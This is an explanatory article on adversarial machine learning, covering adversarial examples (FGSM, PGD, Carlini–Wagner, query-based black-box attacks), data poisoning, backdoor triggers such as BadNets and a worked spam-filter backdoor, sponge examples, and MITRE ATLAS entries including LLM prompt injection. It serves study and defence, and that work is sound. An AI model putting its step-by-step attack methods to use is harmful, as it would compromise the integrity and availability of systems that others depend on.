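# Adversarial data against machine learning: adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoor triggers

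## What is adversarial data, and what are its three kinds?

Adversarial data is data that someone has designed to make a machine-learning system misbehave. It can be an input to the trained system, such as a photograph with a few altered pixels, or material slipped into the system's training data. Such attacks exist for image classifiers, speech recognisers, malware detectors and chatbots. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning.

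Spam filtering illustrates the main kinds of adversarial data. Suppose a spammer wants to get an advertisement past a company's spam filter. He can reword the advertisement until the filter lets it through. He can slip mislabelled mail into the company's training data, so that the filter learns to classify advertisements like his as legitimate. Or he can slip in a batch of spam messages that all contain the same odd phrase and are all labelled "legitimate". The filter then lets through any message containing that phrase, but treats other mail as before.

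The reworded advertisement is an adversarial example, an input altered so that an already trained model gives the wrong output. Mislabelling the training mail is data poisoning, which means adding, removing or altering training data to change what a model learns. The odd phrase is a trigger. It activates a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Poisoning is a common way to plant a backdoor, so the two categories overlap. Backdoors are still worth treating separately because a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test and misbehave only when the trigger is present.

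### What training does, and where an attacker can interfere

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. In a simple spam filter every word in the vocabulary has one parameter, a weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words that occur in a message, plus a constant b that applies to all messages:

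s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the message and 0 otherwise. A score s above zero means spam. The score also converts into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is one half when s is zero.

The company sets the filter's weights by training it on messages that people have already labelled. Training uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is on an example. The usual loss is −ln p for a spam message and −ln(1 − p) for a legitimate one. For spam, the loss is near zero when the filter is almost certain the message is spam and large when it is almost certain the message is legitimate. The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one per parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter grows. Training repeatedly goes through the whole collection, moving every parameter a small step against its slope,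 until the loss stops falling. In this filter the slope for weight wᵢ is (p − y)xᵢ, where y is 1 if the label is "spam" and 0 if it is "legitimate". After training, the parameters stay fixed and the company uses the filter on new mail. Many companies retrain their filters from time to time on mail that users have reported, and a poisoner can exploit that.

A hypothetical spam filter has b = −1 and weights of 2 for "prize", 1 for "free", −1.5 for "meeting" and −1 for "agenda". An advertisement containing "prize" and "free" scores 2, which gives an 88% probability of spam, so the filter blocks it.

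The spammer who rewords his message changes the x's and leaves the weights alone. If he adds "meeting" and "agenda", the score drops to −0.5 and the message passes, though any human reader still sees an advertisement. If he has the weights, he can use the slope of the loss with respect to each input, (p − y)wᵢ, to find which words raise the filter's error fastest. This is nearly the same calculation as training, except that the attacker changes the input to raise the loss instead of changing the parameters to lower it.

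A poisoner leaves his advertisement unchanged and alters the filter's weights instead. Suppose he gets the advertisement into the training data with the label "legitimate". Each training step on that sample then lowers b and the weights of "prize" and "free". With a step size of 0.5, one step lowers the advertisement's score from 2 to about 0.7, and a second lowers it to about −0.3, so the filter lets it through. Real training data also contains a lot of correctly labelled mail, which pulls the weights back up, so this toy example doesn't show how much poisoned data a real attack needs.

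For a backdoor, the attacker picks a word that almost never occurs in honest mail and puts it into spam messages labelled "legitimate". Training can most easily fit both these samples and the honest mail by giving the word a large negative weight, say −6, and leaving the other weights roughly unchanged. The advertisement now scores −4 with the word but still about 2 without it, so a test on ordinary mail finds nothing wrong.

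Image classifiers and language models have millions or billions of parameters in many layers, but they too learn by following the gradient of a loss. A large language model is trained in more than one round. The first is pretraining on a large general corpus, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant or an agent, using examples of good answers and feedback on the model's own answers. Fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers do it during post-training, and customers do it to adapt a model they have bought or downloaded. The data for these rounds comes from different sources and different people handle it, so an attacker has several opportunities to poison it.

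### The threat model

The danger from adversarial data depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and limits, which researchers describe in a threat model. An attack that works under one threat model may be useless under another, and a defence may fail if the attacker knows slightly more than the threat model assumes.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attackers' goals by the property of the system they want to break. An attack on availability keeps other people from getting timely and reliable service from the system. An attack on integrity aims to make the system produce outputs the attacker chooses, as all three of the spammer's tricks do. An attack on privacy extracts information about the training data or the model. For generative AI (systems that produce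 text, images or other content), the taxonomy adds misuse, which means getting around the protections a developer has built in against harmful uses.

Each of the three kinds of adversarial data can serve more than one of these goals. Most adversarial examples are meant to compromise integrity, but an attacker can also craft inputs that make a model waste time and electricity, which Vassilev and colleagues classify as an attack on availability. Poisoning can target integrity or availability. Their index lists backdoors in generative AI under both privacy and integrity.

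Researchers usually divide attacks by how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs or has no access at all. Gray-box attacks fall in between; the attacker might know the network's architecture but not the values of its parameters. Researchers study white-box attacks because they want to know how a system fares in the worst case, even if such an attack seems unlikely against a model that a company keeps on its own servers. They also study them because anyone can download the parameters of an open model.

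An attacker's access to a model is separate from their knowledge of it. Someone who has downloaded an open model knows all its parameters but still cannot alter the copy that a bank is running. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six capabilities. Four are forms of control: over some of the training data, the inputs the model receives in use, the model's parameters, or the source code of the learning software. Another is query access, the ability to send inputs and see the answers. The sixth is a restriction: the attacker can submit training samples but cannot choose their labels. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to the services that collect suspicious software, but the services decide its label using antivirus signatures and similar tools. Poisoning under that restriction is called clean-label poisoning, and its samples carry labels that look correct to a human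 checker.

The last part of a threat model is a numerical limit on the attacker. For an adversarial example, the limit is a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of size. If x is the original and x′ the altered version, the condition is ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where the bars stand for the chosen measure. For an image, this might be the largest change to any one pixel; for the spam filter, it might be the number of added words. Without this limit the problem is trivial, since the spammer could send a different message. For poisoning, the limit is an amount of data, stated as a poison rate (poisoned data as a share of the training set) or a poison count (the number of poisoned samples). A hundred poisoned messages among 100,000 are a rate of 0.1% and a count of 100, and the same hundred among ten million are a rate of 0.001%.

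Threat models matter more in machine learning than in some other parts of computer security. Modern cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers adopt most defences because they seem to work in experiments against the attacks tried so far.

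### How MITRE catalogues these attacks

MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, also keeps *ATLAS* (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, 2020), a public list of attack techniques that practitioners can use, with a number and a short description for each. In the July 2026 release, technique AML.T0043 is titled "Craft Adversarial Data". MITRE uses "adversarial data" more narrowly than the general definition, to mean model inputs modified to have the attacker's desired effect, which leaves out poisoned training data.

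MITRE lists five methods under that number. In white-box optimisation, the attacker has full access to the target and computes the altered input directly, which according to the catalogue gives the most effective results against that target. In black-box optimisation, the attacker queries the target and adjusts the input based on the answers. This needs far less access, but it is generally less effective, takes more queries, and may run through an interface that the victim is monitoring. Black-box transfer avoids most of those queries. The attacker computes an adversarial example against a surrogate, a model he holds and uses in place of the target, and relies on the example working against the target too. In manual modification, the attacker changes the parts of the input that he suspects the model relies on and tries again until something passes, as the spammer does when he rewords by hunch.

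The fifth method, inserting a backdoor trigger, does not quite belong with the others because it exploits a weakness that somebody put in the model, whereas in the other four the attacker looks for a weakness the model already has. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker has little left to compute. MITRE's *Craft Adversarial Data*, a page on the same entry in its D3FEND catalogue, names only the other four methods.

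A backdoor needs two entries because planting it and activating it are separate acts. MITRE puts the planting under AML.T0018.000, "Poison AI Model", and notes that trigger insertion goes together with it. BadNets, which Gu and colleagues built in 2017, shows both steps. Vassilev and colleagues call it the first backdoor poisoning attack. Gu's team added a small patch to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to a class they chose. After training, they could put the patch on a new image and the classifier would assign it to that class. The two acts may be months apart, and a defender can intervene at either, by screening the training data or by screening inputs during use. Vassilev and colleagues say that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and inputs in use. That seems a little too strong if the trigger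 occurs without the attacker's help, as a date or a product name can.

The release separates several other things that people might loosely call adversarial data. It also lists the type of system each entry applies to: predictive AI, which outputs a label or a number; generative AI; or agentic AI, which takes actions with software tools.

| Entry | Title | What it covers | Systems listed |
|---|---|---|---|
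| AML.T0043 | Craft Adversarial Data | Altered inputs to a model, by the five methods | Predictive |
| AML.T0020 | Training Data Poisoning | Added, removed or changed samples, labels and feedback | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| AML.T0018.000 | Poison AI Model | Changes to a model's weights, made directly or through training | Predictive, generative, agentic |
| AML.T0051 | LLM Prompt Injection | Prompts that make a language model act in unintended ways | Generative, agentic |

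When a spammer plants a trigger phrase through the training mail, his attack therefore falls under three entries: AML.T0020 for the data, AML.T0018.000 for the resulting model, and the trigger entry under AML.T0043 for the message he later sends. An analyst recording a backdoored chatbot can use an entry for planting the backdoor but not the one for inserting the trigger, because the last column limits all of AML.T0043 to predictive AI.

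### From spam filters to image classifiers

Much of the early work was also on spam. At a conference on spam at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming presented two attacks on POPFile, a mail filter that learned from its users. One failed, and the other worked but was impractical. In the same year, according to Vassilev and colleagues, Dalvi and colleagues, as well as Lowd and Meek, demonstrated adversarial examples against linear classifiers in spam filters. A linear classifier, like the model in the worked example above, adds up weights and compares the total with a threshold.

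The first known attack on training followed soon after, in 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues targeted a system that learned to recognise computer worms from network traffic. They fed it suspicious-looking traffic with fake regularities, from which it derived misleading signatures. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters that learned from word frequencies. They wrote training messages that were correctly labelled as spam but contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter then began to block legitimate mail. This is an attack on availability, since people stop using a filter that blocks mail they want. It also shows that poisoning does not depend on false labels, because the messages really were spam.

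In 2013, the groups around Szegedy and Biggio independently found that applying gradient optimisation to the attacker's objective was an effective general method for making adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues used it on linear classifiers and small neural networks that separate malicious inputs from benign ones. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", showed that it also worked on deep neural networks for image classification. Images suit the method particularly well because a pixel's brightness, unlike the presence of a word in a message, can change by a tiny amount. An attacker can therefore follow the gradient directly and spread the change over thousands of pixels until a human observer no longer notices it.

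## How is an adversarial example computed when the attacker has the model?

An attacker who has a model's parameters can find an adversarial example by calculation, with much the same tools that trained the model. Take an image classifier with parameters θ, an image x of n pixels whose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the correct label y. The classifier's loss on the image is L(θ, x, y). The attacker keeps θ and y fixed and looks for the change δ that solves

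maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

while every pixel of x + δ stays between 0 and 1, so that the result is still an image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, showed that several earlier attacks are attempts at this one problem, some cruder than others.

For a deep network, nobody can find the highest loss within the budget exactly, because the loss has many separate peaks there. But the attacker can still raise the loss by following its slope. Backpropagation, the procedure used in training, works backwards through the layers to compute the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter. It can also compute the slope with respect to every pixel, which takes about as much computation as one training step on that image.

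### Measuring the change, and choosing a goal

The meaning of the budget ε depends on how the attacker measures the size of δ. The L∞ size is the largest change to any single pixel, so an L∞ budget of 0.03 lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 3% of the brightness range. The L2 size is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²), which stays small if the change is faint everywhere or confined to a few pixels. The L0 size is the number of pixels changed.

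The same change can have very different sizes under these measures. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). A shift of 8/255 in all of them, the usual budget for that set, has an L∞ size of 0.03 and an L2 size of about 1.7. Carlini and Wagner (2016) acknowledge in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three measures matches human perception exactly. A budget can also be too large for a meaningful test. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey.

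An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong label t and lowers the loss for t. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so Carlini and Wagner report results separately for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one.

### The linear case

The simplest classifier to attack has the same form as the spam filter described earlier, a score s = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, with pixels in place of words. Suppose it has 10,000 pixels, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and the L∞ budget is 0.03. A change δ moves the score by w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ. To lower the score as much as possible, the attacker darkens pixels with positive weights and brightens pixels with negative weights, each by 0.03. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.03 = 0.0003,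 and all 10,000 together lower it by 3. An image that scored 2 (a probability of 88%) now scores −1 (27%).

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 0.03, the contributions are still 0.0003 each in size, but the positive and negative ones mostly cancel. Squaring their total gives 10,000 squared terms of 0.0003² each, plus the products of different pixels' contributions, which are positive as often as negative and average out to zero. The average square is therefore 10,000 × 0.0003², and its square root gives the typical size of the total, √10,000 × 0.0003 = 0.03.

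So the effect of aligned changes on the score grows with n, while the effect of random ones grows only with √n. The ratio between them is √n, which is 100 here and would be 1,000 with a million pixels. For random noise to bring the score of 2 down to zero, its effect would have to be 67 times larger than usual, which in practice never happens. A classifier can therefore tolerate camera noise and still fail on a calculated change that is no larger at any pixel.

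Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If an image has n pixels and the weights have average size m, changing each pixel by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though ε stays the same. On a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Random noise was a poor substitute for the attack in training. A network trained on digits with random noise added still got 86% to 90% of the calculated examples wrong, about the same as a network trained without noise.

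### The fast gradient sign method

A deep network has no single list of weights that links pixels to the score, but close to a given image its loss is roughly linear:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ

where gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel i. This is the linear case again, with slopes in place of weights. Each pixel has its own separate limit, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time, by setting δᵢ to +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative. The result is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

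x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

∇ₓL is the list of all the slopes. Under an L∞ budget, only their signs matter, because even a pixel with a tiny slope can move by the full ε without limiting how far the others can move. Under an L2 budget, moving one pixel further leaves less room to move the others, so the best step is proportional to the slopes, δ = ε·g/‖g‖₂, where g = ∇ₓL.

FGSM needs one gradient per image and is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with ε = 0.25 on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, against a maxout network, a type of neural network current at the time. The network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Changes of this size are visible, but people can still read the digits easily. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave to a photograph,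 using a much smaller step, about the size of the smallest brightness difference an ordinary image file can store.

### Projected gradient descent

FGSM trusts the slopes at the original image over the whole distance ε. In a deep network they change along the way, and a pixel that was worth brightening at the start may be worth darkening once the others have moved. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues established as the standard attack, takes many small steps and recomputes the slopes at each one:

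1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Project back into the budget. Under L∞ this means returning any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest permitted value, and keeping it between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If there is time, start again from another random point and keep the result with the highest loss.

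In symbols, steps 2 to 4 are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))), where Π stands for the projection. Take a pixel with original value 0.50, ε = 0.03 and α = 0.01. It may range from 0.47 to 0.53. If it stands at 0.525 and its slope is positive, the step takes it to 0.535 and the projection returns it to 0.53. If the slope later turns negative, the pixel can come back down, which FGSM has no way of doing. (The name says "descent" because the attacker descends on the negative of the loss.)

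PGD's extra computation may hardly matter against an ordinary network. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST classifier's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4% at ε = 0.3. The extra computation matters more against networks that have been adversarially trained, meaning trained on adversarial examples. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. With a budget of 8/255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points. Their adversarially trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

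Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The loss peaks it reached were about as far apart as random points in the budget, but they were nearly equal in height, with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks, though they grant that a few isolated ones could exist. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a later attack may lower.

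### The smallest change that works

FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the worst result within it. The attacker can also look for the smallest change that works. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues set out to minimise ‖δ‖₂ on condition that the classifier gives x + δ a chosen label t. That condition is hard for gradient methods to handle because the label stays the same under most small changes and then jumps. They replaced it with a penalty, minimising the loss for label t plus a multiple of the size of δ, and searched for the multiple that gave the smallest successful change.

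Carlini and Wagner kept this plan and looked for a better penalty. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

with, in their preferred version,

f(x′) = max( largest Zᵢ(x′) among the labels i ≠ t, minus Zₜ(x′); −κ )

The Z's are the logits, the raw scores for each label before the network converts them to probabilities. While another label outscores the target, f is positive. Once the target leads by κ, f stops falling. After that, the search can only improve by making δ smaller. With κ = 0, the target only has to tie with the highest-scoring other label, and a larger κ produces a more confident misclassification.

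Logits change at a much steadier rate than probabilities. When a network is almost certain of the correct label, a small change in the image barely changes the target's probability. Carlini and Wagner measured a slope of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the adversarial example. With probabilities, a constant c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, and the search moves quickly to the target without keeping δ small. Of the seven penalties they compared, the worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier researchers had used. It needed changes about three times as large as the best penalty did.

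The attacker still has to choose the constant c. If c is too small, the image doesn't change enough for the attack to work, and if c is too large, δ is larger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that succeeds by halving the range 20 times, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. This takes 200,000 gradients for one image, compared with one for FGSM, although they note that about a thousand steps per round usually give a similar result. To keep the pixels valid, they write x + δ as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any v, and search over v without limits. Finally, they round each pixel to one of the 256 levels of an image file and check that the attack still works, because rounding can undo such small changes.

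For the L0 and L2 measures, their changes were two to ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks, with a 100% success rate. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could give an image any label by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. They also broke defensive distillation, a training method that earlier attacks had almost never defeated. Those attacks had failed because they searched badly for adversarial examples that did exist.

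The more elaborate Carlini–Wagner penalty seems to add little when measuring accuracy within a fixed budget. When Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with it on the CIFAR-10 network described above, the network's accuracy was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% under the ordinary loss.

### Is local linearity the cause?

These methods find adversarial examples but don't explain why a network that classifies ordinary photographs so well has them. There was still no agreed explanation in March 2026, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

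Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the near-linearity of deep networks, whereas earlier explanations had blamed extreme non-linearity. Linear models have adversarial examples too, and designers build deep networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. If the network is close to linear around an image, thousands of tiny changes can add up as they do in the worked example. The success of a one-step attack supports this explanation, as does a measurement by Carlini and Wagner. They followed the target's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, for 1,000 images from each of two test sets, and found that it changed mostly linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

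There is also evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that their input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) gives a way to compute where a line through input space crosses from one region to the next. In its experiments, an image and its FGSM version lay in different regions, and there were more crossings in the FGSM direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. One could reply that a network can still be nearly linear across many regions, since the number of regions doesn't measure how much the slope changes between them.

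PGD's better results are harder to reconcile with the linear account. If the loss were linear across the budget, no attack could do better than a single step, but on the CIFAR-10 network above, twenty steps lowered accuracy by another ten points.

The linear account also doesn't explain where the weights come from. The product εmn grows with the number of pixels only if the average weight m does not shrink as n rises. With weights a hundred times smaller, the attack in the worked example would have moved the score by 0.03 instead of 3.0. Something in the data or the training must therefore favour weights that make the classifier fragile. Tanay and Griffin proposed one possible cause in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). Natural images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. The boundary between two classes can tilt so that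 it runs close to the images along a direction in which they hardly vary, and testing on ordinary images would never reveal the tilt.

### Are they inevitable in high dimensions?

Another group of theories is based on the number of pixels. In spaces with very many dimensions, most points lie close to the boundary of any sizeable region. For example, random black-and-white images of 10,000 pixels can be sorted by whether white or black pixels are in the majority. The number of white pixels typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so flipping that many pixels, 0.5% of the image, usually changes the class. Even rare errors can be close to typical images. If a classifier is wrong only on images with more than 5,150 white pixels, about one image in 750, a typical image is still only about 150 flips, or 1.5% of its pixels, away from an error.

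Several theorists have argued along these lines that any classifier with some test error must have adversarial examples nearby. The argument is weakest when it moves from random images to photographs, which occupy a tiny and highly structured part of the space. The number of pixels also can't explain why the changes that fool networks do not fool people. Nor can it explain why some networks resist attack far better than others that receive the same images, since, as Salvatore and colleagues note, the dimension of the input space is fixed while robustness varies.

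### Are they useful features that people cannot see?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. If the two classes are labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful when y·f(x) is positive on average, so that it helps predict the label. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is called a non-robust feature.

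A small example shows why training would favour such features. Suppose feature A averages +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Feature B averages +0.01 and −0.01, with a spread of 0.01. B separates the classes better, because its averages are two spreads apart and A's are only one. If the features vary independently, the best linear classifier weights each by its average divided by the square of its spread, which gives 0.5 for A and 100 for B. An image with average values for the first class scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 100 × 0.01 = 1.25. Lowering B by 0.02 reduces the score to −0.75 and changes the label, while lowering A by the same amount reduces the score by only 0.01. The weights are correct for the data, but the classifier is vulnerable because the attacker's changes are limited on a different scale from the data's own. Ilyas and colleagues prove this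 in a more general model with two bell-shaped classes.

To find out whether real images contain such features, they built a training set in which nothing visible predicted the label. For each training image, they chose another class at random, used a standard classifier to compute a small change towards that class, and labelled the altered image with it. A dog altered slightly towards "cat" was labelled "cat", although any human would still see a dog. They then trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

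If adversarial changes were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table shows the networks' accuracy on the ordinary test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, target class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
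| Altered images, target class fixed by the original class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row shows the more demanding test. Every dog might be labelled "cat" and every cat "ship", so a network that learned from the visible shapes would learn a consistent rule that fails on the test images. The network still did far better than chance, so it must have also learned the faint patterns. With random targets, the small changes may carry traces of robust features too, but a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found that these account for only a small amount of accuracy.

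Ilyas and colleagues also made a training set that kept mainly the features a robust network uses. A classifier trained on it in the ordinary way had good accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images. When they built the set from a standard network instead, the new classifier had almost no robustness. A classifier's robustness therefore depends on its training data as well as on how it learns. The theory also offers a reason why adversarial examples often transfer to other models, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar non-robust features.

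Non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example, and Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that they do. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful the non-robust features are in general. Ilyas and colleagues extracted them with classifiers trained on labels, but if the features were as useful as natural ones, a network should also be able to learn good representations from them alone. Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment shows only that the patterns exist and that networks use them, and why human vision ignores them remains an open question.

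### The 2026 comparison of machine and human perception

Salvatore and colleagues ask how many images a network would confidently call a cat. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all possible images that it assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample these images, they start from random noise and follow the gradient that increases the class probability until that probability passes 0.9. This procedure is nearly the same as the PGD attack, except that it doesn't limit how far the image can move from its starting point.

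They then estimate how many dimensions the samples spread over. One of their measures, the participation ratio, is (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is how much the samples vary in the i-th independent direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and D if it is equal in all D directions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robust accuracy, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the real photographs in a class. On ImageNet, it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard network, compared with roughly 20 for photographs. They found the same gap in CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and it was just as large when the text was a meaningless string of letters.

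Their explanation is that a set spread over nearly every direction passes close to every image, so a short step moves a picture of a dog into the "cat" set. If so, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and those sets should lie further from a random starting point. Both predictions held across 18 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to more than 70%. Even the most robust networks had a participation ratio of around 250, far above that of photographs. Almost all samples looked like noise to a human, but a few from the lowest-dimensional classes of the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer.

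This account explains differences between networks that receive the same images, which the older geometric theories could not. But the evidence is a correlation, since nobody trained these networks to have lower-dimensional sets and then checked whether they became more robust. Part of the correlation may also come from the sampling. Every sample begins as noise that varies in all 3,072 directions, and the climb stops as soon as the probability reaches 0.9. In a fragile network that happens after a short distance, so the samples are still mostly noise and the participation ratio is bound to be high. The high dimension and the short distance would then both result from the same fragility.

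The supporting calculation is also some way from a real attack. Salvatore and colleagues model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D, and derive an expected squared distance from a random point of about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. For CIFAR-10 this falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional set to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 per pixel can cover a squared distance of only about 3. The model gives the direction of the effect, then, but it does not predict that the attack will succeed.

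The human side of the comparison is also uncertain because it is based on photographs from the test sets, while people can recognise cats in drawings and through heavy static too. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) also questions whether some of the apparent gap between human and machine perception comes from how researchers compare them.

The theories conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest. Near-linearity explains how little computation an attacker needs to find these inputs, and non-robust features explain why training produces a classifier with such weights. Salvatore and colleagues object that relying on a few fragile features would not explain why robust networks have lower-dimensional sets overall, and no one has yet connected the two findings.

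### Sponge examples

An attacker can also target a service's availability. If he replaces the loss with the energy or time the model uses, the same kind of search produces a sponge example, an input that makes the model do as much computation as possible. The predicted label can still be correct.

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the idea in 2020, and *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* summarises the two effects they exploited. The first is that some specialised chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero. In many networks a unit outputs zero when the sum of its inputs is negative, so an image that makes fewer units output zero uses more energy on these chips. The second is that inputs of the same size can need very different amounts of computation. A translation system, for instance, has to run again for every piece of text it produces, so a short input that leads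 to a long output needs a lot of computation.

*The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) describes two ways to compute a sponge image. An attacker who has the model's parameters can follow gradients. The count of non-zero units has no useful gradient, so he needs a smooth substitute, such as the total size of the units' outputs. Without the parameters, he can use a genetic algorithm, which starts with a pool of random images, keeps those that take the most energy or time to process, combines and alters them, and repeats. The paper also derives simpler attacks that work about as well in a fraction of the computing time.

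The largest reported effects are on language systems. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), Shumailov and colleagues raised energy use and delay by a factor of roughly 30 on language models whose parameters they had. Without the parameters, they used a single input to raise a commercial translation service's response time from about a millisecond to several seconds. Those systems date from 2020, and attackers have since gained more kinds of target. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, lists attacks on object detectors and on networks that adjust how much they compute for each input, and the 2026 paper extends them to spiking neural networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses to save energy. An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't need a special input. In *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022) altered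 a few of the training updates so that the finished model used more energy on every input, which almost completely cancelled the savings from the specialised chips.

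## How does an attacker work without the model's parameters?

Most companies that sell access to a model keep its parameters on their own servers, so an outsider cannot compute the slopes that PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack follow. The attacker's other options depend on what the service returns, which may be a confidence score for each label or only the predicted label. Sometimes the attacker cannot send test inputs or prefers not to.

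### Confidence scores

If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can work out the loss for any image he sends, since the loss is −ln of the probability of the correct label. He can then measure its slope by trial. He brightens pixel i by a small amount h, darkens it by the same amount, and compares the two losses:

gᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is an image that is 1 at pixel i and 0 everywhere else. If the loss is 0.7003 after brightening pixel i by 0.01 and 0.6997 after darkening it by 0.01, the slope is 0.0006/0.02 = 0.03. This method is called finite differences. An attacker who has the slopes for all the pixels can use them in any white-box attack.

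*ZOO* (2017) combined finite differences with the Carlini–Wagner penalty. The penalty needs logits, which services rarely return, so the attack uses the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This doesn't change the penalty, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. A survey from the same year, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes the results as comparable to those of the original white-box attack.

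This method needs many queries. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and each needs two queries, so one estimate of the gradient takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of PGD would take about six million. Comparing each brightened image with the original instead of a darkened one roughly halves the count, but the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the two-sided version, which uses the darkened image, generally gives a better estimate. ZOO reduces the number of queries by measuring and changing only a small random subset of the values at each step.

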